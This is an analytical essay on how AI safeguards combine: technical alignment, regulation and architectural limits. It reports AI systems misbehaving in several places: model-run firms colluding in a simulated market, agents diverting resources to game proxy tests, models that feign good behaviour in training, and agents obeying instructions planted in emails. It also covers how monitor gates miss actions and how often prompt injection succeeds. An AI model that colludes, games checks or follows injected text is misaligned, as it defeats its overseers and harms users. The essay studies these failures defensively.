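# Technical alignment, regulation and architectural enforcement: how three ways of controlling AI systems combine

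## Three ways to control an AI system, and how safeguards combine

Developers, companies and governments keep AI systems from causing harm in three broad ways. They train models to behave well, they make and apply laws that bind the people who build and use the models, and they build limits into the software, networks and chips around the models. A safeguard is any single measure of this kind that is meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Most organisations that make serious use of AI rely on several safeguards at once, so it matters how the safeguards combine as well as how good each one is.

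Technical alignment shapes what a model tends to do, mainly through training, so that it acts as its developers and users intend. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like those they rated highly. Regulation consists of binding public rules on the people and companies that build, supply or use AI, together with the courts and agencies that apply those rules. It affects a model only by changing what these people and companies must do and what they stand to lose. Architectural enforcement uses limits in the software, network or hardware around a model to block actions or allow them only under certain conditions, whatever the model is inclined to do.

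Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools, to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Through technical alignment, the developer, who trained and supplied the model, taught it to refuse when one customer asks for another's home address. Regulation applies to the shop, which is the deployer, the party that puts the model to use. Privacy law exposes the shop to a fine if an address leaks anyway, which gives the manager a reason to test the agent before connecting it to the inbox. Architectural enforcement is a limit built into the payment system, which rejects any refund above $200, however persuasive the customer was. This limit holds even if the model is badly trained, but it doesn't protect addresses or prevent a thousand mistaken refunds of $199.

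Some safeguards are themselves AI models. A deployer may have a second model read each action the agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. The second model's judgement comes from training, but it sits outside the agent and can stop an action whatever the agent is inclined to do, so it counts as architectural enforcement, though a fallible form of it. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which it acts, and notes that incidents often involve both.

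### Lessig's four constraints

The idea that software can govern conduct much as law does is older than today's AI. In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. By architecture he meant the physical world as people find it, including the parts people made, such as a wall that limits snooping or a highway that keeps the residents of two neighbourhoods apart. On the internet the equivalent is code, the software and hardware that let users do some things and make others impossible.

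The four differ in when they affect behavior. Law works through the threat of a penalty after the act. Norms also rely on later penalties, imposed by a community instead of a court, but people can absorb a norm so well that it guides them before they act. Markets and architecture constrain people at the moment they act.

Regulation and architectural enforcement correspond closely to Lessig's law and architecture. The nearest counterpart to technical alignment is an internalised norm, but the match is inexact because Lessig wrote about people, and no government can adjust a citizen's dispositions as directly as a developer adjusts a model's. Markets affect all three approaches to AI, though they are not one of the three, since a developer that spends heavily on safety may lose business to one that does not.

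Lessig also showed that law often works through the other constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, but it can also tax cigarettes (the market), pay for an advertising campaign (norms), or require manufacturers to cut the nicotine, which Lessig called regulating the "code" of cigarettes. For the internet, Lessig imagined a statute requiring browser makers to add a children's mode. The browser would signal that the user was a minor, and websites that received the signal would have to block harmful material. Such a law would limit what a child can reach without threatening the child with punishment. AI regulation can work the same way, by requiring developers to train a model differently or deployers to restrict its permissions. The law and the technical measure are then steps in one process.

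Lessig wrote that the four constraints "may complement each other, or they may compete". AI researchers have only begun to study when each happens. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) sorts controls on AI into ten layers, from physical hardware through training to public governance, and notes that little work has examined whether methods at different layers can operate together. In one of Perrier's examples, a model design that is easier to interpret might improve later training, while a poor supply of training data could undermine even a sophisticated filter on the model's output.

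### Complements and substitutes

*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, uses a definition of complementarity from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts: two activities are complements if doing more of one increases the returns from doing more of the other. We can apply this definition to two safeguards, A and B, by comparing how much harm a fixed improvement in A prevents when B is weak and when B is strong. The safeguards are complements if the improvement prevents more harm when B is strong, and substitutes if it prevents less.

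People who work on AI safety usually use "complementary layers" more loosely, to mean that each layer catches what another lets through. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues for layering on the grounds that layers can prevent a harmful event even if one of them fails. It illustrates this with the "Swiss cheese" diagram from accident research, in which every slice has holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. The diagram is a sound argument for having more than one safeguard, but it doesn't help anyone decide which safeguard to improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

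The Swiss cheese diagram shows a backup structure, in which harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Halving one miss rate to 5% lowers the combined rate to 0.5%, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. If the other safeguard already misses only 2%, the combined rate starts at 0.2%, and the same halving lowers it by 0.1 points, a fifth as much. By the economic test, safeguards that back each other up are therefore substitutes at the margin, even though they look complementary in the diagram.

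The result applies only to marginal improvements. Removing either of the two safeguards with 10% miss rates would raise the harm from 1% to 10%, so both are needed. The result also depends on measuring harm in percentage points. In proportional terms, halving one safeguard's miss rate halves the harm regardless of what the other safeguard does. Percentage points are the better unit for weighing the cost of an improvement against the accidents it would prevent.

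*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies backup reasoning to laboratory safety. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots a different but overlapping 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of hazards, so the assistant catches most of what the researcher misses despite spotting fewer hazards overall. The argument depends on the two making different kinds of mistakes, since a language model does not get tired or grow careless after months of routine.

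Other safeguards work only if every part works. A law that requires companies to report dangerous AI incidents, for example, protects the public only if a company's logs capture the incident and the regulator acts on the report. If each part works 50% of the time, the whole works 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Raising one part to 90% raises the whole to 45%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the other part is already at 90%, the same improvement raises the whole from 45% to 81%, a gain of 36 points. The two parts are complements because improving one increases the gain from improving the other.

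If two safeguards work with probabilities *a* and *b*, a chain succeeds with probability *ab* and a backup pair succeeds with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*. Because the product term is positive in the chain and negative in the backup pair, a higher *b* makes an increase in *a* worth more in a chain and less in a backup pair.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian considers three ways a system's reliability can depend on people's efforts. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on the least effort anyone makes, which resembles a chain. In the "best shot" case, it depends on the greatest effort, which resembles a backup. In the third case, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Varian was concerned that, because everyone benefits from reliability, each contributor is tempted to leave the work to others.

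The same two safeguards can form either a chain or a backup, depending on how a deployer connects them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran 1,119 labelled agent actions past five gates, which are programs that check an action before it takes effect. One gate consisted of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Each gate could allow an action, warn, block it, or return "review", which passes the decision to a human. Of the 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, one judge, GPT-5.5, sent 47 to review. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those 47 count as caught, but 9.8% if they count as not stopped because no human is available to review them. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on which way the reviews were counted. This judge and the human reviewer form a chain for the actions the judge escalates, whereas a human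 who independently checked every action would be a backup.

### Shared failure

The backup arithmetic holds only if safeguards miss independently. Often a single cause defeats several at once, and multiplying their miss rates then greatly underestimates the chance that they all miss. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the work on measuring it, because a reactor's safety depends on redundant pumps and generators.

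A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple version called the beta factor model. It divides each component's failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a part β*Q* in which the whole group fails together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of cases independently, harm gets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a common cause (β = 0.2), each misses 8% of cases for its own reasons, and all three miss another 2% together. Harm then gets through about 0.08³ + 0.02, or roughly 2% of the time, which is twenty times as often.

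Nearly all of that 2% comes from the weakness the safeguards share. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points. Halving the shared fraction would lower it by almost a full point, even with the miss rates unchanged. The model is crude because it ignores causes that defeat only two of the three safeguards, and the NRC uses a more detailed one for its own assessments. According to the handbook, the simpler model is still useful where information about common causes is scarce.

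Using different designs helps less if the designs share a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven versions of the same emergency pump. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote separate versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also reports a recent repetition with AI, across 224 programming problems and twelve models, in which a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

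Do the methods of AI safety fail together in this way? Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took up the question for technical alignment. They begin from the stakes. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They then went through seven techniques and asked which of seven adverse conditions could defeat each one:

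- the safe method costs more than developers will pay, in money or performance (the "safety tax");
- AI capabilities grow extremely high or jump suddenly;
- models start early in their development to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow further training, for instance on insecure code, produces broad misconduct;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
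- good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's outputs | All except cost and collusion |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates them against written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
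| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except early deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception; poor carry-over |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the results | Cost; poor carry-over |

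The main finding is that the techniques in the first three rows, the cheap ones that fit current ways of building models, share almost all their weaknesses, so stacking them adds much less protection than you would expect from the number of layers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share the fewest weaknesses with those three, but they are expensive, and a company in a race has little reason to pay for them. Debate and representation engineering cover most of each other's gaps at moderate cost, though both remain vulnerable to poor carry-over, which threatens six of the seven techniques.

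The entries in the table are judgements, and some are questionable. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai acknowledge in the accompanying text that either might occur. They call the analysis exploratory and assign no probabilities to the conditions. They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they suggest are promising additions because they work so differently from alignment techniques. Their result therefore concerns overlap within technical alignment and doesn't cover how alignment overlaps with law or with limits on an AI system's actions.

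Yang's experiment measured one part of architectural enforcement. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges from the same vendor, each missing 10.5%, would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many. Switching to a judge from another vendor brought no clear advantage. Part of the overlap may arise because some actions are hard for any language model to assess, but Yang's estimates of that part ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

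The good result for rules plus a judge needs qualifying. The rules missed 53% of cases about cloud services, which they did not cover. No attacker studied the gates, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang's stricter statistical test failed to detect a connection, but that does not establish independence. A safeguard's own score can also be a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting "review" as a miss), yet it stopped nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

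One response is to divide safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on autonomous systems, takes this approach. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating the holes in safeguards as random. It surveys past disasters and traces them to the structure of the systems and of the organisations running them, which adding another safeguard would not change.

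### Interference

Improving either of two substitutes still reduces harm, though by less. In a third relation, interference, one safeguard makes another worse. The test is to strengthen the first, leave the second unchanged, and check whether the second now misses more. Suppose two backups each miss 10% of harm, and an improvement cuts the first's miss rate to 5% but raises the second's to 30%. The share of harm that gets past both rises from 1% to 1.5%. The change reduces harm only if the second's miss rate stays below 20%.

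The best-documented cases come from machine-learning security. They usually take a slightly different form, in which a defence against one risk worsens another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed many such side effects and proposed that most arise through overfitting and memorisation, meaning how closely a model fits its training data. From this they predicted two interactions that nobody had examined, and their experiments confirmed both. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such effects, gives the example of adversarial training. Developers train a model on hostile inputs to make it more resistant to them, but this can also make it more prone to leak private data and treat groups unfairly.

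Training agents involves similar trade-offs. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes how training a model to follow its user's intentions more closely helps it ignore hostile instructions hidden in a document, but also makes it easier for a persuasive user to extract the deployer's confidential instructions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that added safety training can make a model less safe. It offers this as a claim for others to refute, and supports it with a case in which training against attacks left a model worse off.

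Safeguards can also interfere with one another through people's behaviour. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan examined proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and warned that extra guards could increase the danger. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons. Common-mode error is another name for shared failure. Social shirking means that each guard relies on the others to stay alert. Overcompensation means that an organisation takes greater risks because it feels better protected, which economists call risk compensation. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three reasons.

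## Economic models and a market experiment on combining safeguards

Safety rules require a company to take precautions in advance, while liability makes it pay for the harm it causes. Economists generally treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to administer, as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) observed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Governments often use both. For example, a drug maker must test a new medicine before selling it and can still be sued afterwards.

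### Liability and safety rules

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) explained why using both can make sense. Liability leaves precautions to the company, which knows its own risks better than a regulator does, but a court can't take more from the company than it owns, and victims may never sue. A regulator can require precautions however little the company owns, but has to set one standard for companies whose risks differ.

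Suppose an accident at a company would cost other people $100 million, and the company has $20 million in assets. A precaution costing $500,000 would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so it is worth its price. But the company can lose at most $20 million, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $200,000, and it has no financial reason to pay. If victims sue only half the time, the saving drops to $100,000.

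In Shavell's notation, society wants the company to choose the spending on care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is the company's assets.

A regulator that required the precaution would also impose it on a competitor whose accidents would cost only $10 million, because it can't tell the two companies apart. The competitor would then spend $500,000 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little.

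When regulation and liability both apply, each company takes either the care the rule requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can then relax the standard, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies beyond it. This spares the safer companies some expense.

Shavell's 1983 working paper gives a numerical example in which accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the company. A regulator acting alone would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

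Companies like the one with $20 million in assets are in this last position. If we read Shavell's thousands as millions, so that accidents cost between $10 million and $100 million, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen rule for these companies, even when victims always sue. Companies that can pay for all the harm they do and are always sued need no rule. For companies between these extremes, it is best to combine a rule with liability.

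In this model, liability and safety rules are substitutes at the margin by the previous section's test, because stronger liability leaves fewer companies for a stricter rule to affect. Having both can still be worthwhile, just as having two backups can be. An extension of the model adds another reason for rules, which is that the regulator may know something about the risk that the companies don't. A regulator that collects incident reports from every AI developer could have such information.

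Shavell's argument depends on companies not always paying for all the harm they cause. Kolstad and colleagues found a reason for using both regulation and liability that holds even if every company can pay and every victim sues. They studied negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions without knowing how much care the court will require.

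Extra care then makes an accident less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent. A company with a good idea of what courts demand tends to take more care than society needs, because a little extra care almost eliminates the risk of having to pay. A company with very little idea tends to take too little, because a little extra care hardly changes its chances in court and it may avoid liability with less. A company also takes too little care when care is expensive or when it expects courts to be lenient.

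A minimum safety rule helps when companies would otherwise take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues assume that no court will demand less than the regulator does, so the rule rules out the most lenient judgments. A company then takes more care, even if it already exceeded the minimum. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the level of care it wants. If companies were already taking too much care, the rule would only add to the waste.

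The 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could say how much care was appropriate. Developers of AI agents probably face similar uncertainty, which favours combining a minimum rule with liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, treated its main claim as a conjecture and completed the formal argument. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds a case in which money can't fully compensate the victim, for instance because the victim has died.

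Kolstad and colleagues call the two policies complements because using both can be better than using liability alone. This is a weaker claim than the previous section's test requires. But the policies are more closely linked in their model than in Shavell's, because a company that nobody could sue would have no reason to do more than the required minimum.

### When cheaper safety leads to more capability

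These models examine how carefully a company carries out an activity, but treat the activity and its scale as fixed. In practice, a company that becomes safer may also take more risks, the risk compensation that Sagan warned of at nuclear sites. For AI, the concern is that developers will respond to cheaper safety by building more capable systems or releasing them sooner.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance trade-off model to study this. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle about why a safety discovery might fail to reduce risk. In the puzzle, researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

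*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a closely related model in which each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Safety determines the probability of a disaster, and performance determines how well the developer competes. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety and a discovery makes the same level of safety available for $20 million. The developer can keep spending $40 million and become safer, or it can move $20 million to performance and be exactly as likely to cause a disaster as before.

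More capable systems may also need more protection, which can make the result worse. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of a disaster is proportional to *k*/*s*, where *k* is capability and *s* is the strength of the protection. A discovery that doubles *s* halves the risk if *k* stays the same. If developers respond by making their systems 50% more capable, the risk falls by only a quarter. If they double capability, the risk stays the same as before the discovery, and if they go further, it rises.

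Developers are more likely to respond this strongly when a small lead in performance wins many customers and when other people would bear most of the losses from a disaster. The second condition is the problem Shavell described, in which a company can't lose more than it owns. Danger can also slow competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. An endless race is possible in the model when the risk is low but not when it is high, so a measure that lowers the risk could also keep the race going.

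This shows how technical alignment and regulation could be complements, though it isn't evidence about how much real developers compensate. If developers would respond to the discovery by doubling capability, the discovery would prevent no harm on its own, but it would halve the risk if a law held capability where it was.

### Pinter's model of agents that divert computing capacity

Markets might also restrain a misaligned agent without a regulator's help, because the resources it misuses are valuable. Pinter (2026) examines this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper dated 25 November. Pinter models a whole economy in which wages adjust until every worker has a job.

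Each company owns an amount *A* of AI capacity and hands it over to an AI agent. The agent spends *a* on useful work and diverts *b* to an unauthorised task, so that *A* = *a* + *b*. At a software company, for instance, the agent might spend computing power on passing performance tests without producing software that works. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

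*J* = *m*(*X*) Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the company's profit at current wages and prices, and *f*(*b*) is a "proxy score", the agent's own measure of success at the unauthorised task. In the main version *f*(*b*) = ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀), so diverting more always raises the score, but by less and less. ψ is the weight the agent gives the score, and *b*₀ affects how quickly the gains shrink.

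The remaining term, *m*(*X*), is the share of profits that companies expect to keep. It depends on *X*, the total capacity that agents divert across the economy, because diversion can cause a disaster that hurts every company. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents harming a firm other than their owner. In the model, the disaster happens with probability *q*(*X*) = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If it happens, people keep a fraction ρ of their income. The expected share is therefore *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

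The agent keeps diverting capacity until the expected profit it gives up on the next unit equals the gain in its score:

*m*(*X*) Π*ₐ* = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work (Π*ₐ*), reduced to allow for disasters. The right side is what the same unit would add to the score. If the left side is at least as large as the right side when *b* is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so a misaligned agent may behave well as long as useful work pays enough.

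Two forces act on this balance, one of which Pinter calls price discipline. When agents divert more capacity, less is left for companies' employees to work with, so companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI make each remaining unit of useful work more profitable. Since the agent's objective includes profit as well as its score, this discourages it from diverting more.

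The other force, aggregate risk, pushes the opposite way. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the profit that companies expect to keep. The risk doesn't lower the proxy score, because an agent that passes a test today gets the credit even if a disaster later wipes out the company's income. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert even more.

If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's examples, in which a disaster destroys 99% of output and ψ is 0.023, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%. Under the formula for *q*, the chance of disaster is roughly 14% in the good outcome and 99% in the bad one. A third solution exists at 35%, but small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it. Each of the two outcomes sustains itself. For example, if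 agents expect little diversion, useful work looks profitable, so they divert little.

The benefit of technical alignment therefore depends on how far it lowers ψ. Lowering ψ from 0.023 to 0.018 would make it possible for agents to divert nothing, but the bad outcome would also remain possible. Lowering it below about 0.0167 would remove the bad outcome. Only the bad outcome is possible when ψ is above about 0.0272.

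Pinter also finds that companies can buy too much AI capacity, since each ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. Whether a tax on capacity helps depends on which industry it falls on. In an example with two industries, a small tax on the first raises welfare, but a tax on the second lowers it, because expanding the second industry draws agents in the first back to useful work. Taxing both still raises welfare. Like Shavell's regulator, a government setting separate rates would need to know a lot about the companies it was taxing.

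#### Paying for more checking

In section 5.7 of the paper, owners can pay to verify their agents' work, for example with hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for code that doesn't do its job. Checking at intensity *s* reduces the weight on the proxy score to ψe^(−*s*). The tests are outside the agent, as architectural enforcement is, but they make diversion less rewarding rather than blocking it.

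More checking reduces diversion, but part of the effect disappears when every company does it, because useful production grows, companies compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which weakens the price discipline that was already holding agents back. Without a shared risk of disaster, companies acting independently would check slightly too much, and a small coordinated cut in checking would raise welfare. With a shared risk, extra checking also makes disasters less likely, so it could raise or lower welfare overall.

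The result is clearer if all companies move a little money from capacity to checking, cutting capacity by *b*₀ + *b* times each small increase in checking. If they start from the spending they would have chosen for themselves, this costs nothing extra. Before any change in the risk of disaster, it also leaves useful work the same, because the cut comes entirely out of the capacity that agents were diverting. The risk then falls, which encourages agents to do more useful work, and people are better off. This requires that agents already divert some capacity and that the risk feedback isn't strong enough to run away.

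Checking and price discipline are partial substitutes in this model, since more of one weakens the other. Checking and limits on capacity work well together, but Pinter doesn't show that they are complements in the strict sense, which would require comparing the value of extra checking at different levels of capacity.

#### What the model assumes, and its numbers

Price discipline works only because the agent's objective includes its company's profit. Otherwise, the agent would not respond to wages. The main model also assumes that companies can't produce anything without AI, that the number of workers is fixed, and that each agent is too small to affect wages or the shared risk. If one controller directed the agents of many companies, diversion could rise or fall. If a disaster reduced the proxy score by the same proportion as profits, the risk feedback would disappear.

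Nobody has measured how much AI agents value a proxy score, so Pinter asked language models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software companies over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would remain afterward.

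With the models' central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and only one outcome is possible. The risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But the low diversion was mostly an input, because the models estimated it directly. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of disaster is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values, all within the ranges one response gave, that again makes several outcomes possible.

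The exercise makes the model's assumptions explicit and shows which ones matter, but it doesn't measure anything about real agents. The language models gave conflicting answers about what counted as diversion, and Pinter could not confirm exactly which versions had produced them. Even agreement among language models is weak evidence, because they can make the same errors, as Yang's judges did in the previous section.

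### Rules in the prompt and rules enforced from outside

Pinter assumes that agents respond to costs. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do. They put pairs of language models in charge of competing firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm could make two products. Lin and colleagues had previously found that language models in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm concentrating on a different product. The models did this even though they were not told to collude and could not talk to each other.

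The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the models tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written "constitution" that forbade collusion, with no penalty for breaking it. In the third, one program checked the market for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or firms changing their output in step, and a second program imposed penalties from a published list. These began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and, as a last resort, temporary suspension from the market. Firms could also earn back good standing, and the models read a notice about their status every round.

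The researchers paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a copy of itself and with each of the other two. These six pairings gave 90 runs per condition. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing market concentration and each firm's degree of specialisation with the levels that independent competition would produce.

| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules enforced from outside |
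|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rule made no reliable difference. It seemed to help when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, lowering the average score from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the rule than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. Treating each pairing as one observation gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairings.

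Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result through deterrence. Collusion stops being profitable when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $500 and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to cost at least $1,000. This is close to Shavell's reasoning about liability, but unlike real courts, the simulated authority sees every firm's output and collects its fines automatically.

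Even so, the threat alone was rarely enough, and most firms apparently had to be warned or penalized before they changed course. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one of these.

Another problem is that the collusion score uses the same two measures that the program penalised, concentration and specialisation. Firms might have learned to reduce both while still keeping prices high. The fall in profits suggests real competition, but some of it may reflect the fines. The researchers acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. The models are also far from the strongest now available, and stronger ones might follow a written rule more reliably or find better ways around the penalties.

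The results provide little evidence about technical alignment, because a rule in a prompt is an instruction that nobody trained the models to follow. The enforced rules combine regulation and architectural enforcement. Fines, like a law, make some choices expensive but leave the firm free to choose its output, while a suspension forces output to zero.

No run combined the written constitution with the penalties, so the experiment didn't directly test whether they are complements. The results for severe collusion still limit the answer. The constitution alone was associated with five fewer severe cases out of 90, a difference that could be chance. With the penalties alone, only five severe cases remained, so adding the constitution could prevent at most five more. The two therefore can't be complements on that measure, and they are substitutes if the constitution would have prevented fewer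 than five.

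## Agents that read untrusted text: train the model or restrict its actions

In the market experiment, a rule in the prompt did little to change the models' behaviour. Agents that read emails and web pages can have the opposite problem of following instructions their operators never gave. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent treats that sentence as an instruction, it will send the stranger the inbox. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

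A prompt injection is direct when the user types the instruction, usually to override the developer's rules, and indirect when someone else plants it in material the agent reads. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, and Willison knew of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of a text while only processing another part as data.

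### How far training helps

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trains its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.21% for Astra, released in September.

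Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers targeting Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. In a July 2026 Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

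Repeated attempts matter because planting text takes little effort. If every attack on Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 hostile emails would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on one try to 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have brought it to 99%. Attacks therefore seem to succeed easily in some situations and almost never in others.

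The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

The success rate also depends on the attacker. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A better attacker than GPT-Red might likewise succeed against Astra more than 0.21% of the time. Training therefore makes attacks less likely to succeed, and much less likely in recent models, but does not rule out success. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

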